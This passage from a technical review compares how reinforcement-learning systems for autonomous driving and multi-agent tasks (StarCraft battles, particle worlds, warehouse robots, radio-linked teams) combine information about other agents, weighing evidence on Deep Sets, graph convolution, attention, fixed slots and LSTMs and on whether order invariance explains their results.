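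The first system used the 20 fixed slots described earlier. The second used an occupancy grid, an overhead map of the road in which each occupied cell holds the relative speed of the car there. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the map, processed the grid. The other two received a list of all cars within 80 metres. DeepSet-Q encoded each car and added up the codes, and Set2Set-Q used an LSTM that applies attention to the set repeatedly.

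The table gives mean scores, with the standard deviation across training runs in the first column of results. For the last two columns, Huegle and colleagues retrained the networks only on scenes with at most six surrounding cars.

| Fusion method | 30 cars | 90 cars | 30 cars, restricted training | 90 cars, restricted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 215.5 (±1.6) | 126.7 | 213.9 | 117.1 |
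| Occupancy grid | 203.2 (±4.2) | 123.9 | 179.6 | 106.6 |
| Fixed slots | 201.6 (±7.2) | 121.2 | 187.3 | 113.4 |
| Set2Set | 165.0 (±27.2) | 110.0 | 150.1 | 103.6 |

Like the other three systems, the grid does not depend on the order in which the sensor lists the cars, because each car's position on the road determines its cell. Order sensitivity therefore cannot explain any of the differences in the table. Set2Set is exactly invariant but had the lowest score in every column, so invariance alone is not enough for good driving.

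Set2Set may have done badly because its summary of the traffic was too small. Huegle and colleagues applied attention to the three features of each car without encoding them first, and they list the LSTM's size as only six. The Deep Sets network encoded each car as 80 numbers and summed these encodings. The search for good configurations varied the number of LSTM layers and rounds of attention, but not the LSTM's width. Huegle and colleagues also note that recurrent networks are hard to train, especially when outcomes are very random. The large differences between Set2Set's training runs are consistent with this. A wider Set2Set with encoded inputs might have scored much higher, so the result is weak evidence against the method in general.

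Deep Sets probably does better than the slots and the grid because it receives the exact distance and speed of every car in range, while the slots leave out some cars and the grid rounds each position to a cell. Deep Sets also shares its weights across all cars, unlike the slot network, and this probably also helps.

This sharing may explain why Deep Sets lost the least from restricted training, at least in light traffic. When training included at most six surrounding cars, Deep Sets lost less than 1% of its score with 30 cars on the road, while the fixed slots lost 7% and the grid 12%. With 90 cars, however, Deep Sets lost 8% and the fixed slots 6%. If cars are evenly spaced, about five are within range when there are 30 on the road and about 14 when there are 90. In the denser traffic, Deep Sets therefore had to process sums over far more cars than in training.

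The comparison did not include a plain LSTM that reads the cars one by one, so it does not show how such an LSTM would have performed with the same data and tuning effort.

### Adding links between neighbours

A second comparison tested how much it helps to include information about relations between cars when every method ignores list order. In *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019) again used the circular motorway and added a graph-convolution layer between the encoder and the sum of a Deep Sets network. In the better of two versions, the graph linked every car to the nearest cars ahead and behind in its own lane and the lanes beside it, with stronger links between closer cars.

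Over ten training runs, graph convolution did better than Deep Sets at every traffic level except the lightest. With 90 cars, the difference had a p-value of 0.0011. The cars' distances and lanes already determined the graph's links, so the graph added no new information about the traffic. Working out the relations in advance seems to have been enough to help.

This makes the adjacency matrix a plausible reason for GCQ's lead over the LSTM also. Graph convolution beat a method that was already invariant, so it can have advantages unrelated to order. The effect may differ in size between the two experiments, because Dong and colleagues controlled many vehicles at once and their matrix also represented radio links.

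A graph that connected the learning car to its immediate neighbours, but not those neighbours to one another, did nearly as well as one with more links. Huegle and colleagues infer that interactions with the direct neighbours matter most.

They also tested a network that encodes six cars with shared weights and concatenates the results in fixed slots, one each for the car ahead and the car behind in the learning car's lane and in each adjacent lane. Although it received information about only six cars, it did better than Deep Sets in dense traffic. Summing mixes the cars' codes, whereas separate slots let later layers compare particular cars directly, such as the car ahead and the car behind on the left. Concatenation can therefore work well when each slot has a fixed meaning, which was not the case for the arbitrary lists in the motorway example.

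Graph convolution scored higher than these six slots with 90 cars, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.085). Huegle and colleagues count this result as significant because they use a threshold of 0.1, but it would not be significant at the 0.05 threshold most researchers use.

The advantage of graph convolution also depended on the traffic scenario. In a more complex one, with lorries, motorcycles and extra fast lanes that started and ended, a pooling network did slightly better than one with graph convolution. Huegle and colleagues suggest that the car had fewer interactions to deal with there.

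### Attention at an intersection

Leurent and Mercat compared methods on a task in which a car must negotiate a left turn across a four-way intersection with simulated drivers, who yield according to fixed priorities. The steering is automatic, so at each step the car only chooses whether to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. It earns a reward of 1 while driving at full speed and loses 5 if it crashes.

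The three networks were a feedforward network given a padded list of vehicles, a convolutional network given an occupancy grid, and a network that applies attention from the car to the other vehicles. Leurent and Mercat gave them similar numbers of weights, between 30,000 and 34,000, and the same training settings. They trained each network 120 times for 4,000 episodes, so chance differences between training runs are a much smaller concern than in the other early studies.

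The networks learned very different behaviour:

- With the padded list, the car drove fast but often crashed. It had learned to accelerate for short-term reward without making use of the information about other vehicles.
- With the grid, it learned to brake before the intersection, but then waited until the whole intersection was clear. Its total reward was only slightly higher.
- With attention, it slowed down when necessary and drove through gaps in the traffic. It earned clearly more reward than either of the others.

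Invariance alone does not explain why attention did better than the padded list, because the grid is also invariant and the car that used it drove far too cautiously. The grid's cells were two metres wide, which may be too coarse for judging whether a gap is large enough. Attention uses exact positions and speeds, processes all vehicles with shared parameters, and lets the network give more weight to those on a collision course.

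The learned weights fit this last explanation. One of the network's two sets of attention weights concentrated on vehicles from the left, and the other on vehicles from the front and right. Weights in both sets increased as vehicles came closer. In one case, the car had stopped for an approaching vehicle whose destination was unclear. Once that vehicle began to turn right, its attention weight dropped and the car pulled away. These examples illustrate how the network may use the information, but they do not measure how much of its success depends on the weights.

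The padded list performed worse for several reasons. It was order-sensitive, had separate weights for each slot and could not easily give priority to particular vehicles. Leurent and Mercat did not train a list network with shared weights, or one with the vehicles sorted by a meaningful rule, so the experiment does not show how much each reason contributed.

### A learned sum in place of a sorted list

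Duan and colleagues report that their pooling method, Encoding Sum and Concatenation, improves the accuracy of "policy learning" by 62.2%. The figure comes from the supervised tests on six invented functions described earlier, which involved no reinforcement learning or simulated driving.

The 62.2% is the average reduction in prediction error compared with a network that received the vehicles in sorted order. The reduction ranged from about 34% for one function of 20 vehicles to 89% for another. Duan and colleagues gave each network the same number of hidden layers and neurons to make them comparable. Sorting also removes the effect of the original order, so the gain may come from shared weights or from the absence of jumps when two vehicles change rank.

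In a related study, *Encoding Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Autonomous Driving in Multi-lane Scenarios*, Duan, Ren and colleagues (2021) applied the method to reinforcement learning. They added it to DSAC, an algorithm whose critic estimates a whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the average, and called the combination E-DSAC. Their simulated road had four lanes and was based on a 32-kilometre stretch of a Chinese motorway. The car controlled its own steering and acceleration, and earned reward for driving fast, smoothly, legally and at a safe distance from others.

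In the most informative comparison, DSAC and E-DSAC both received data on the six nearest vehicles. DSAC received the data as a list sorted by distance, while E-DSAC encoded each vehicle and summed the encodings. Over five training runs, E-DSAC reached an average return (total reward) of 14,398, compared with 4,556 for DSAC. A version of E-DSAC that received data on all visible vehicles did only slightly better, so on this road little of the gain came from handling a varying number of vehicles.

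Duan and colleagues write that the two systems differ only in the permutation-invariant representation and the network that produces it. But that network is a substantial difference. It has five hidden layers of 128 neurons, about as many layers as the policy or the critic, so E-DSAC processes each vehicle through roughly twice as many layers as DSAC. In the supervised tests, the sorted-list network had extra layers to compensate, but Duan and colleagues mention no such adjustment in describing the driving experiment. A fairer test would give DSAC a deeper network, or encode each of the six vehicles with shared weights and then concatenate the codes in sorted order.

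A threefold return also does not mean the car drove three times as well. In a separate set of 100 simulations, E-DSAC averaged 113 km/h and DSAC about 100 km/h. E-DSAC changed into faster lanes, while DSAC tended to stay behind slower vehicles. The reward subtracts 0.6 times the square of the shortfall from 120 km/h, with the shortfall in metres per second. At the two average speeds, this penalty is about 2 points per step for E-DSAC and 19 for DSAC. Over a full 500-step episode, the difference is about 8,000 points, which would account for most of the gap in return.

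The researchers also put the trained E-DSAC policy in a real car. The policy steered around simulated vehicles on a 170-metre road while a separate system held the speed near 20 km/h. They did not run DSAC in the car, so the demonstration adds no evidence about which fusion method is better.

### Driving studies from 2025 and 2026

The comparisons above date from 2019 to 2021 and used small networks on short stretches of simulated road. More recent driving studies tend to change several other things along with the fusion method, which makes the method's effect harder to isolate.

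In *COIN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained groups of cars to drive through crowded intersections, roundabouts and bottlenecks. Each car acts on its own observation, but during training a central critic combines information from all the cars. A learned model first summarises how each other car affects the one the critic is evaluating. Attention over a fully connected graph then combines these summaries with the cars' states and actions.

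The study's baselines include three versions of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, whose critics receive different information. Comparing these versions with each other comes closer to a simple swap of fusion methods than the comparison with COIN does. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destination, averaged over eight training runs with 20 test episodes each.

| Information about other cars in the critic | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck |
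|---|---|---|---|
| None (IPPO) | 70.0 | 67.0 | 71.5 |
| Average of neighbours' states (MFPO) | 70.0 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Information from all cars (CPPO) | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.1 |

Averaging the neighbours' information is permutation-invariant, but at the intersection and the roundabout it did no better than leaving the neighbours out, and at the bottleneck it did worse. Averaging may have been of so little use because it loses information. A critic that combined information from all cars did better than averaging at the roundabout and bottleneck but worse at the intersection, and no method was best in every scenario.

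COIN reached 88.8%, 90.7% and 96.3%, but it also uses a different learning algorithm, TD3. Plain TD3, whose critic receives no information about other cars, reached 72.7%, 81.1% and 87.9%, so much of COIN's lead over the PPO versions at the roundabout and bottleneck comes from the algorithm. Attention alone did not guarantee good results. TraCo, an earlier system that applies attention to nearby cars, did about as well as plain TD3 at the intersection and bottleneck, and clearly worse at the roundabout, with 72.1%.

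Zhang and colleagues also tested COIN with parts removed. Without graph attention, the success rate fell from 88.8% to 81.9% at the intersection and from 90.7% to 86.3% at the roundabout. Collisions at the intersection rose from 3.9% to 11.3% of cars, although the cars that arrived took fewer steps. The attention layer seems to have made driving safer but somewhat slower. The description does not specify what replaced the layer, and a simple sum would also have been permutation-invariant. The result is therefore evidence that attention was useful in this critic, but not that it helped by removing order sensitivity.

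Attention and graph networks appear to be common in current research on multi-vehicle driving, though it would take a systematic survey to establish how often researchers choose each. Zhang and colleagues describe several other recent systems that use attention to select important neighbours or to combine messages from nearby vehicles. *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports extensive recent use of graph networks and Transformers, which are networks built from layers of attention.

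Han and colleagues still use fixed slots. They describe each automated vehicle's surroundings with 38 numbers, eight for the vehicle itself and five for each of up to six neighbours. They concatenate the neighbours' features and fill empty slots with zeros, much as the padded-list baseline did in 2019. When more than six vehicles are in range, they keep the six that compete most directly with the vehicle for road space. They add a separate fixed-length description of how the vehicles' movements affect one another. They object to graph networks because a designer has to decide in advance how information passes between vehicles and may leave out important details of how the vehicles interact.

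## Comparisons of fusion methods in other multi-agent tasks

Team games and robot simulations often involve more agents than driving studies do, and three different networks can combine information from these agents. The policy combines it when agents receive one another's messages or observations. A critic that takes in the whole team combines it during training. Instead of a critic, some methods train a value mixer, which combines the agents' individual Q-values into one Q-value for the team and is not used after training. Any of the three networks can be invariant to the agents' order while the others depend on it, so a gain from an invariant critic is only indirect evidence about invariant policies.

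Most of these studies compare their network with concatenation rather than an LSTM, so they measure how much performance is lost by giving each agent a fixed slot but don't test the effect of reading agents in sequence.

### Averages, recurrent channels and attention

The earliest of these systems, CommNet (Sukhbaatar, Fergus and colleagues, 2016), does not depend on the order of the agents, because they communicate through an average of their messages, passed from layer to layer. A year later, *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* replaced the average with a two-way recurrent channel between agents, which its system, BiCNet, uses in both the policy and the critic. The researchers fixed the order of the agents so that they would keep stable roles and could settle ties between equally good joint plans.

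The BiCNet paper compares BiCNet with its own version of CommNet, with both trained on the same StarCraft battles, given the same possible actions, and tested in 100 games of each battle against the game's built-in AI.

| Battle | CommNet wins | BiCNet wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20 marines against 30 zerglings | 100% | 100% |
| 5 marines against 5 marines | 95% | 92% |
| 15 marines against 16 marines | 68% | 71% |
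| 10 marines against 13 zerglings | 44% | 64% |
| 15 wraiths against 17 wraiths | 47% | 53% |

BiCNet won more often in three of the five battles. But with 100 games each, a difference of up to about 14 points in an evenly matched battle could easily be chance, so only the 20-point lead in the fourth row is clear. That lead could come from the fixed order or from the information CommNet loses by averaging.

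BiCNet also did better than CommNet on a task in which order is irrelevant. Each agent saw one random number and had to output the sum of everyone's numbers. With 10 agents, the average error was 0.97 for BiCNet and 1.18 for CommNet. With 20 agents, the errors were 3.12 and 3.88. An order-sensitive network can evidently learn a good approximation to an invariant function, at least for teams of this size.

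*Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2018) kept the recurrent channel in its system, ATOC, where an attention unit decides when communication is needed and a bidirectional LSTM combines the agents' information.

In *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Dun and colleagues (2018) introduced DGN, a network that ignores the order of neighbouring agents. They write that input order severely affects BiCNet's performance, but they report no experiment in which they reorder its agents. DGN links each agent to its three nearest neighbours and combines their vectors by attention, in two layers. The agent chooses its action using Q-values computed from the result, so its policy does not depend on the order of its neighbours.

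The main test was a battle on a grid between 20 learning agents and 12 stronger enemies. The table gives averages over 30 test games.

| Network | Information from other agents | Mean reward | Kills | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGN | attention over neighbours | 0.91 | 220 | 97 |
| DGN without its steadiness term | attention over neighbours | 0.84 | 208 | 101 |
| The same, with averaging | average over neighbours | 0.50 | 121 | 84 |
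| MFQ | average of neighbours' actions | 0.70 | 193 | 92 |
| CommNet | average over all agents | 0.03 | 7 | 27 |

The steadiness term in the training objective penalises abrupt changes in attention weights between steps. An ordinary Q-network that received only its own view of the grid scored −0.03.

All five networks in the table combine other agents' information without regard to order, so order sensitivity cannot explain why some did better. Replacing attention with averaging in DGN cut the reward from 0.84 to 0.50. Because the rest of the network was unchanged, this drop is a fairly clean measure of what attention adds to a design that is already permutation invariant. The gap in reward between the averaging version of DGN and CommNet suggests that whose information an agent receives also matters.

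DGN also earned more reward than ATOC in the battle, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this to ATOC's LSTM, which they consider worse than attention at capturing relations. This comparison is the closest to the one between graph convolution and an LSTM in driving. But ATOC also decides when agents communicate, so the LSTM is not the only difference.

In another test, the agents were data packets that had to find their way through a network without causing congestion. DGN trained with 20 packets and then ran with more without retraining. With 60 packets, its average delay was 12.6 steps, compared with 15.5 for MFQ and 14.7 for a rule that always takes the shortest path. DGN could handle more packets because every packet uses the same weights and receives information from the same number of neighbours.

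### A permutation-invariant critic

Liu and colleagues put the symmetry in the critic alone. Their Permutation Invariant Critic (PIC) applies two layers of graph convolution to all the agents' observations and actions, takes the maximum over agents, and turns the result into one estimate of future reward. If each row of $H$ holds one agent's vector, a layer computes

$$H' = g\left(\tfrac{1}{N}\,G H W_{\text{other}} + H W_{\text{self}}\right),$$

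where $N$ is the number of agents and $G$ links every agent to all the others but not to itself. The separate matrix $W_{\text{self}}$ keeps the agents distinguishable on this fully connected graph.

The policies in PIC remain ordinary feedforward networks, and each receives only its own agent's observation. PIC therefore does not guarantee that a trained agent will ignore the order in which its observation lists its neighbours. The invariant critic can help only by giving the policies better estimates to learn from.

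One baseline was MADDPG, a standard method whose critic concatenates all the observations and actions. A second used the same critic but shuffled the order of the agents during training. The tasks take place in a simple simulated world of moving particles, where agents must spread out over landmarks, chase prey, or push a large ball to a target. In a mixed version of the landmark task, half the agents are small and fast and half are big and slow. Liu and colleagues trained every system five times. The table gives average rewards for some of the team sizes they tried, and higher is better.

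| Task | Agents | Concatenation | Concatenation, shuffled | PIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 3 | −363 | −362 | −356 |
| Landmarks | 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 |
| Landmarks | 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 |
| Prey | 3 | 39 | 44 | 65 |
| Prey | 15 | 3,983 | 4,198 | 10,139 |
| Prey | 100 | 19,894 | 28,741 | 99,391 |
| Pushing | 3 | −171 | −172 | −155 |
| Pushing | 15 | −2,538 | −2,645 | −2,231 |
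| Landmarks, mixed team | 16 | −3,410 | −3,479 | −1,826 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the gain as 15% to 50%, but their results vary much more widely. With three agents and landmarks, PIC reduced the penalty by only 2%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). It reduced the penalty by 69% with 15 agents and by 13% with 200, the largest team. In the hunt with 100 agents, PIC's reward was five times that of plain concatenation, but runs varied too much for even this difference to reach the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07).

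PIC and the concatenating critic differ in size as well as in invariance. PIC reuses its weights for every agent, so its size hardly depends on the number of agents. With eight agents, PIC has about 40,000 weights and the concatenating critic about 44,000. With 100 agents, PIC has 46,000 and the concatenating critic 413,000. An LSTM also reuses its weights for every agent, so these results show the drawbacks of giving each agent a fixed input slot, not those of recurrence.

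The shuffled baseline helps separate the effect of removing order from the effect of PIC's structure, particularly in small teams. Fifteen agents can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, so shuffling could present only a tiny fraction of the orders in at most three million training steps. Three agents have only six orders, and training could present each one many times in similar situations. Yet shuffling closed only about a fifth of the gap to PIC in the hunt with three agents, and none of it in the pushing task. Much of PIC's advantage in these small teams therefore probably came from its structure, such as the shared weights, and not just from removing the effect of order. Liu and colleagues do not report testing a trained critic on reordered inputs, a test that Thakur and Singhal later ran on robot policies, so it is unknown how far the shuffled critic had learned to ignore order.

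Another experiment changed the graph while keeping the critic invariant. With 15 agents hunting prey, the best PIC policy scored 10,239 when all agents were linked to each other, but only 3,163 when each was linked to its six nearest neighbours. The best policy trained with plain concatenation, which is order-sensitive, scored 4,416, outperforming the PIC policy with restricted links. In the other three tasks, the restricted critics beat concatenation but did worse than the fully connected ones.

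DGN's results suggest the opposite about the number of links. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of neighbours from three to four in a food-sharing task, performance fell back to its level with one neighbour. The two findings are compatible, because a critic has to estimate the whole team's reward, while a policy only has to choose one agent's next action.

### Actions aimed at a particular enemy

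In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a common benchmark, each agent controls one unit, which can stop, move in one of four directions, or attack a particular enemy by number. An invariant network suits the movement actions, because the value of moving north doesn't depend on the order in which the program lists the enemies. That order does determine which enemy each attack action targets, so an invariant network is unsuitable for those actions.

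Suppose a unit faces a badly wounded enemy and a healthy one, listed in that order, and the network computes these Q-values:

| Action | Wounded enemy listed first | Healthy enemy listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Move north | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attack enemy 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Attack enemy 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The second column is correct after the enemies swap places. A fully invariant network would repeat the first column, so the unit would attack the healthy enemy. The network therefore needs invariant outputs for movements and equivariant outputs for attacks.

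*SPECTra* describes a design that provides both. The unit's own vector supplies a single attention query, which gives an invariant summary of everything the unit observes. A recurrent network then combines it with the unit's memory of earlier moments, so the recurrence runs over time and not across neighbours. From the resulting vector $h$, one layer computes the values of moving and stopping. For attacks, the network compares $h$ with each enemy's own encoded vector $e_j$:

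$$Q(\text{attack } j) = (hW_1)\cdot(e_jW_2)$$

Apart from a scaling factor, this is the same kind of score that attention uses. The formula uses the same weights for every enemy, so if two enemies swap places in the list, their attack values swap too.

Hao and colleagues had already met the same requirement in another way with HPN, a network they presented in 2023. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes in one enemy's features and produces the weights for processing that enemy. Because these weights depend on the enemy's features and not on its slot in the list, they stay the same when the enemy moves to a different slot. Adding up the processed vectors gives the invariant part.

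A related design selects weights from a fixed set instead of generating them. *Mobile Cell-Free Massive MIMO with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this design to a wireless network, with one module for invariant actions and another for equivariant ones.

According to *SPECTra*, HPN outperformed earlier designs based on Deep Sets, self-attention and graph networks. Those designs can also ignore order, so something other than order invariance must explain HPN's lead, perhaps the flexibility of having different weights for different enemies.

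In the Google Research Football simulator, a player can choose a long, high or short pass but can't directly choose who receives it. The value of a pass should therefore be invariant to the order of the teammates, so *SPECTra* computes it by pooling over them.

### Symmetry in the value mixer

An invariant policy can still learn from an order-sensitive mixer. The simplest mixer, VDN, adds up the agents' Q-values and so ignores order. QMIX, a popular alternative, passes them through a small network with non-negative weights. Raising one agent's Q-value therefore never lowers the team's, so each agent can safely choose the action with its own highest Q-value. A hypernetwork produces the weights from a concatenated description of the whole battle, which makes standard QMIX sensitive to order.

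*SPECTra* replaces this hypernetwork with an attention-based one, so reordering the agents reorders the weights it produces in the same way. The table compares *SPECTra* with HPN and with UPDeT, an earlier system based on self-attention. The last two columns give each system's number of weights in five-against-five and 20-against-20 battles.

| System | Agent network ignores order | Mixer ignores order | Weights, 5 against 5 | Weights, 20 against 20 |
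|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTra with its own mixer | yes | yes | 72,900 | 72,900 |
| HPN with QMIX | yes | no | 144,488 | 309,128 |
| UPDeT with QMIX | yes | no | 80,903 | 244,583 |
| SPECTra with VDN | yes | yes | 48,326 | 48,326 |
| HPN with VDN | yes | yes | 106,823 | 107,783 |

In a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark that randomises each team's units and starting positions, SPECTra with its own mixer reached higher win rates overall than HPN or UPDeT with QMIX. With VDN, where the agent networks and the mixer all ignore order, SPECTra equalled or beat HPN in most battles. Its remaining advantage is more likely to come from attention than from ignoring order, because attention can concentrate on one enemy, whereas HPN adds up information about all of them.

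To test the mixer separately, the researchers kept SPECTra's agent network and replaced its mixer with QMIX's. SPECTra's invariant mixer led to better results in battles of ten against eleven, which they attribute to its invariance. But the two mixers also differ in structure and size. Judging from the table of weights, SPECTra's mixer has about 25,000 weights in battles of ten against ten, and QMIX's has about 83,000. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of replacing a mixer that has fixed slots, but invariance may account for only part of that benefit.

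SPECTra also transfers between team sizes. The researchers trained it in five-against-five battles and then continued in ten-against-ten ones, once with the same kind of army and once with a different one. The earlier training helped in both cases. In another test, spending the first 30% of training on the smaller battles gave better results than training only on the larger ones.

Ignoring order is not enough for a network to transfer freely between team sizes, because this requires that none of its weights be tied to a particular number of agents. HPN's agent network is invariant where it should be, but its number of weights still depends on team size. With VDN, each additional unit per side adds 64 weights, so a network trained for five units does not fit a team of ten without changes. With QMIX, each additional unit adds far more.

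### One policy for the whole team

Xu and colleagues put the symmetry in a central policy that receives every agent's observation and chooses an action for each agent. In their method, Centralized Permutation Equivariant learning (CPE), a layer computes agent $i$'s new vector as

$$y_i = v(x_i) + \tanh\big(u(\bar{x})\big),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the agents' vectors, and $v$ and $u$ are small learned layers that all agents share. The first term moves with the agent when the list changes, and the second stays the same, so the layer is equivariant. CPE works with existing training methods, including QMIX and a more elaborate mixer called QPLEX.

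The table compares each method's best policy trained with CPE to its best policy trained without it. The StarCraft results are win rates, and the warehouse results are average rewards in a task where four robots fetch shelves and earn one point for each delivery.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with CPE | QPLEX | QPLEX with CPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 6 against 8 | 42.8% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 57.5% |
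| StarCraft, 8 against 9 | 65.9% | 75.9% | 77.5% | 84.4% |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | 99.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| StarCraft, narrow corridor | 93.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Warehouse, tiny | 21.5 | 27.4 | 23.2 | 44.6 |
| Warehouse, small | 3.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 16.5 |

CPE did better than the ordinary policies everywhere except in the largest battle, where those policies already won almost every game. But the ordinary policies choose each agent's action from that agent's own observation, while CPE combines the observations of the whole team. In the warehouse, a robot may need to know which shelf a distant teammate is about to collect, and only CPE has access to that teammate's observation. The gains in the table therefore reflect both the extra information and the network's design.

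Another reason the ordinary policies are not a good test of order sensitivity is that all agents share one network, whose output for an agent doesn't depend on any other agent's row in the list. Reordering the rows reorders the actions in the same way, so these policies are already equivariant in this limited sense.

In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues compared two central policies that received the same information. They trained both with QMIX, one using CPE's layers and the other using an ordinary network that concatenates all the observations. The task was to spread out over landmarks, with four, five or eight agents. The policy with CPE's layers achieved higher reward in all three cases. With four agents, the policies were about the same size (11,650 weights for CPE and 10,900 for concatenation), so a smaller network can't explain CPE's advantage there. With eight agents, CPE had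 13,190 weights and concatenation had 23,720.

This is good evidence that a shared, equivariant design is better than fixed slots for a central policy in this task. It does not show how an LSTM, which would also share its weights, would compare. It also does not show how much of the gain comes from equivariance rather than from learning one set of weights for all agents.

CPE's symmetry is also limited in StarCraft, because it makes an ego agent's fusion of its teammates' observations independent of order, but not the fusion of what the agent itself observes. Each observation is a concatenated list of numbered enemies and allies, and CPE's layers use separate weights for each slot in that list. If the program renumbers the enemies, the policy may respond differently, whereas HPN and SPECTra are designed to choose the same actions under the new numbering.

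### Teams that lose messages

*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies teams of three to five agents in a simulated radio network where distance, obstacles and competing transmissions can block messages. Its system, CLOVER, combines information in a permutation-invariant way in both the policy and training. In the policy, each agent encodes the messages it receives and sums the results. In training, a mixer combines the agents' Q-values along a graph that links two agents only if a message between them arrived.

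In one task, agents search for prey on a grid with an obstacle until every agent has reached the prey. The researchers trained each system five times. With four agents on a ten-by-ten grid, CLOVER needed 19.7 steps on average. QMIX without communication needed 25.0, and QMIX with TarMAC, an earlier method that combines messages by attention, needed 43.0. Attention ignores the order of the messages, but QMIX with TarMAC still did much worse here than QMIX without communication. The researchers suggest that unreliable channels make learning harder for such methods.

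With QMIX's mixer in place of its own and everything else the same, CLOVER took 21.4 steps to complete the search instead of 19.7. In a second task, where at least two lumberjacks must stand next to a tree to cut it down, the same change lowered the average reward from −8.6 to −10.1. These differences are large compared with the variation between training runs. In the search, CLOVER is 5.3 steps faster than QMIX without communication. The mixer accounts for 1.7 of those steps, and communication between agents accounts for most of the rest.

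The CLOVER paper attributes its mixer's benefit mainly to the graph of delivered messages. But QMIX's mixer both lacks the graph and is sensitive to order, so replacing it with CLOVER's changes two properties at once. Testing a permutation-invariant mixer without the graph would separate their effects. The graph would be unnecessary if this mixer performed as well as CLOVER's, and invariance would be unnecessary if it performed like QMIX's.

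Another comparison tested three ways for an agent to combine the messages it receives, using an earlier version of the system without the new mixer. Lower scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over five training runs.

| Combining messages | Prey search | Lumberjacks |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation in a fixed order | 24.0 ± 5.1 | 29.0 ± 3.6 |
| Average, then encode | 21.2 ± 1.0 | 38.2 ± 1.3 |
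| Encode each message, then add | 18.7 ± 0.6 | 22.6 ± 1.3 |

Encoding and adding performed best in both tasks, although its lead over concatenation in the prey search just missed the usual significance threshold because the concatenating network's results varied so much between runs. Concatenation gives each sender a fixed slot, so the comparison again measures how much fixed slots reduce performance, not how much an LSTM does.

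Averaging did slightly better than concatenation in the prey search but much worse with the lumberjacks. If order sensitivity were the main problem, averaging should have done better in both tasks. With the lumberjacks, the information lost by averaging seems to have hurt performance more than concatenation's fixed slots did.

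## Experiments that change only the order of the agents

A reordering test isolates order sensitivity because it changes only the order in which a trained network receives the same neighbours. Comparisons of fusion methods cannot isolate it, because the networks also differ in other ways.

A related kind of experiment trains a separate network on each order, such as closest neighbour first and closest neighbour last. Comparing the networks shows which order is easier to learn from, but not how much a trained network depends on order, because each network receives only one order.

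The two kinds of experiment can give opposite answers. Suppose a car should brake for two neighbours with risk scores 1 and 3, but not for two harmless neighbours that each score 1. The reduced LSTM with its forget gate fixed at 0.5 outputs 3.5 for [1, 3], 2.5 for [3, 1] and 1.5 for [1, 1]. Training can set the braking threshold at 3 if the program always lists the lower score first, and at 2 if it always lists the higher score first. Both trained networks brake correctly with the order they were trained on, so comparing them shows no effect of order. But if the first network receives [3, 1], its output of 2.5 is below its threshold of 3, and the car fails to brake.

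The result of a reordering test also depends on which orders the network was trained on. Duan and colleagues distinguish between training on one sorted order and training on every possible order. A network trained on one order has never received anything like the reordered lists, so a large change in its output is unsurprising and matters in practice only if the program could produce such lists. If the output of a network trained on every order still changes when the agents are reordered, training has failed to remove the sensitivity.

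### Three sorting rules for one LSTM

Everett and colleagues trained separate networks on different orders. They compared three rules for sorting the neighbours that their robot navigation LSTM reads:

- closest last, their usual rule
- closest first
- time to collision, which sorts neighbours by how soon they would hit the robot if both kept their current velocities. This time is often infinite, because the two are not heading towards each other, and the closest-last rule then breaks the tie.

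The networks differed only in the sorting rule, and each rule had five training runs. Training began with 1.5 million episodes of two to four agents and continued with 500,000 episodes of two to ten. A robot received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, a penalty of 0.25 for a collision, and a smaller penalty for coming within 20 centimetres of another agent.

All three sorting rules gave similar rewards over the first million episodes, but closest first was slightly behind by the end of the first stage. When the crowds grew to ten agents, the reward dropped substantially with closest first, dipped a little with time to collision, and hardly changed with closest last. All three rules ended with similar rewards, about 0.93 for closest last. Everett and colleagues conclude that the sorting rule has only a "second order effect" on reward during training.

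Forget gates could explain the temporary drop. Under the closest-first rule, the LSTM reads at most two more neighbours after the nearest one when there are four agents, and at most eight more when there are ten. If every forget gate were 0.9, the nearest neighbour would keep 81% of its original weight after two more neighbours and 43% after eight. Under the closest-last rule, it always keeps its full weight. Further training could raise the forget gates or compensate in other ways, which would fit the recovery.

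The reward in this comparison does not measure how quickly robots reach their goals, so the rules could still differ in efficiency.

In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) also found small differences between sorting rules in simulated air traffic control. Aircraft flew on crossing routes and had to stay at least three nautical miles apart. Every 12 seconds, each one sped up, slowed down or held its speed. One LSTM policy received the other aircraft sorted by distance, and another received them sorted by time to the intersection, because a nearby aircraft may clear the crossing long before the ego aircraft arrives. The table gives the average number of aircraft, out of 30, that left the area without a conflict, over 200 test episodes for each route layout.

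| Route layout | Sorted by distance | Sorted by time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29.95 | 29.97 |
| B | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| C | 29.57 | 29.36 |

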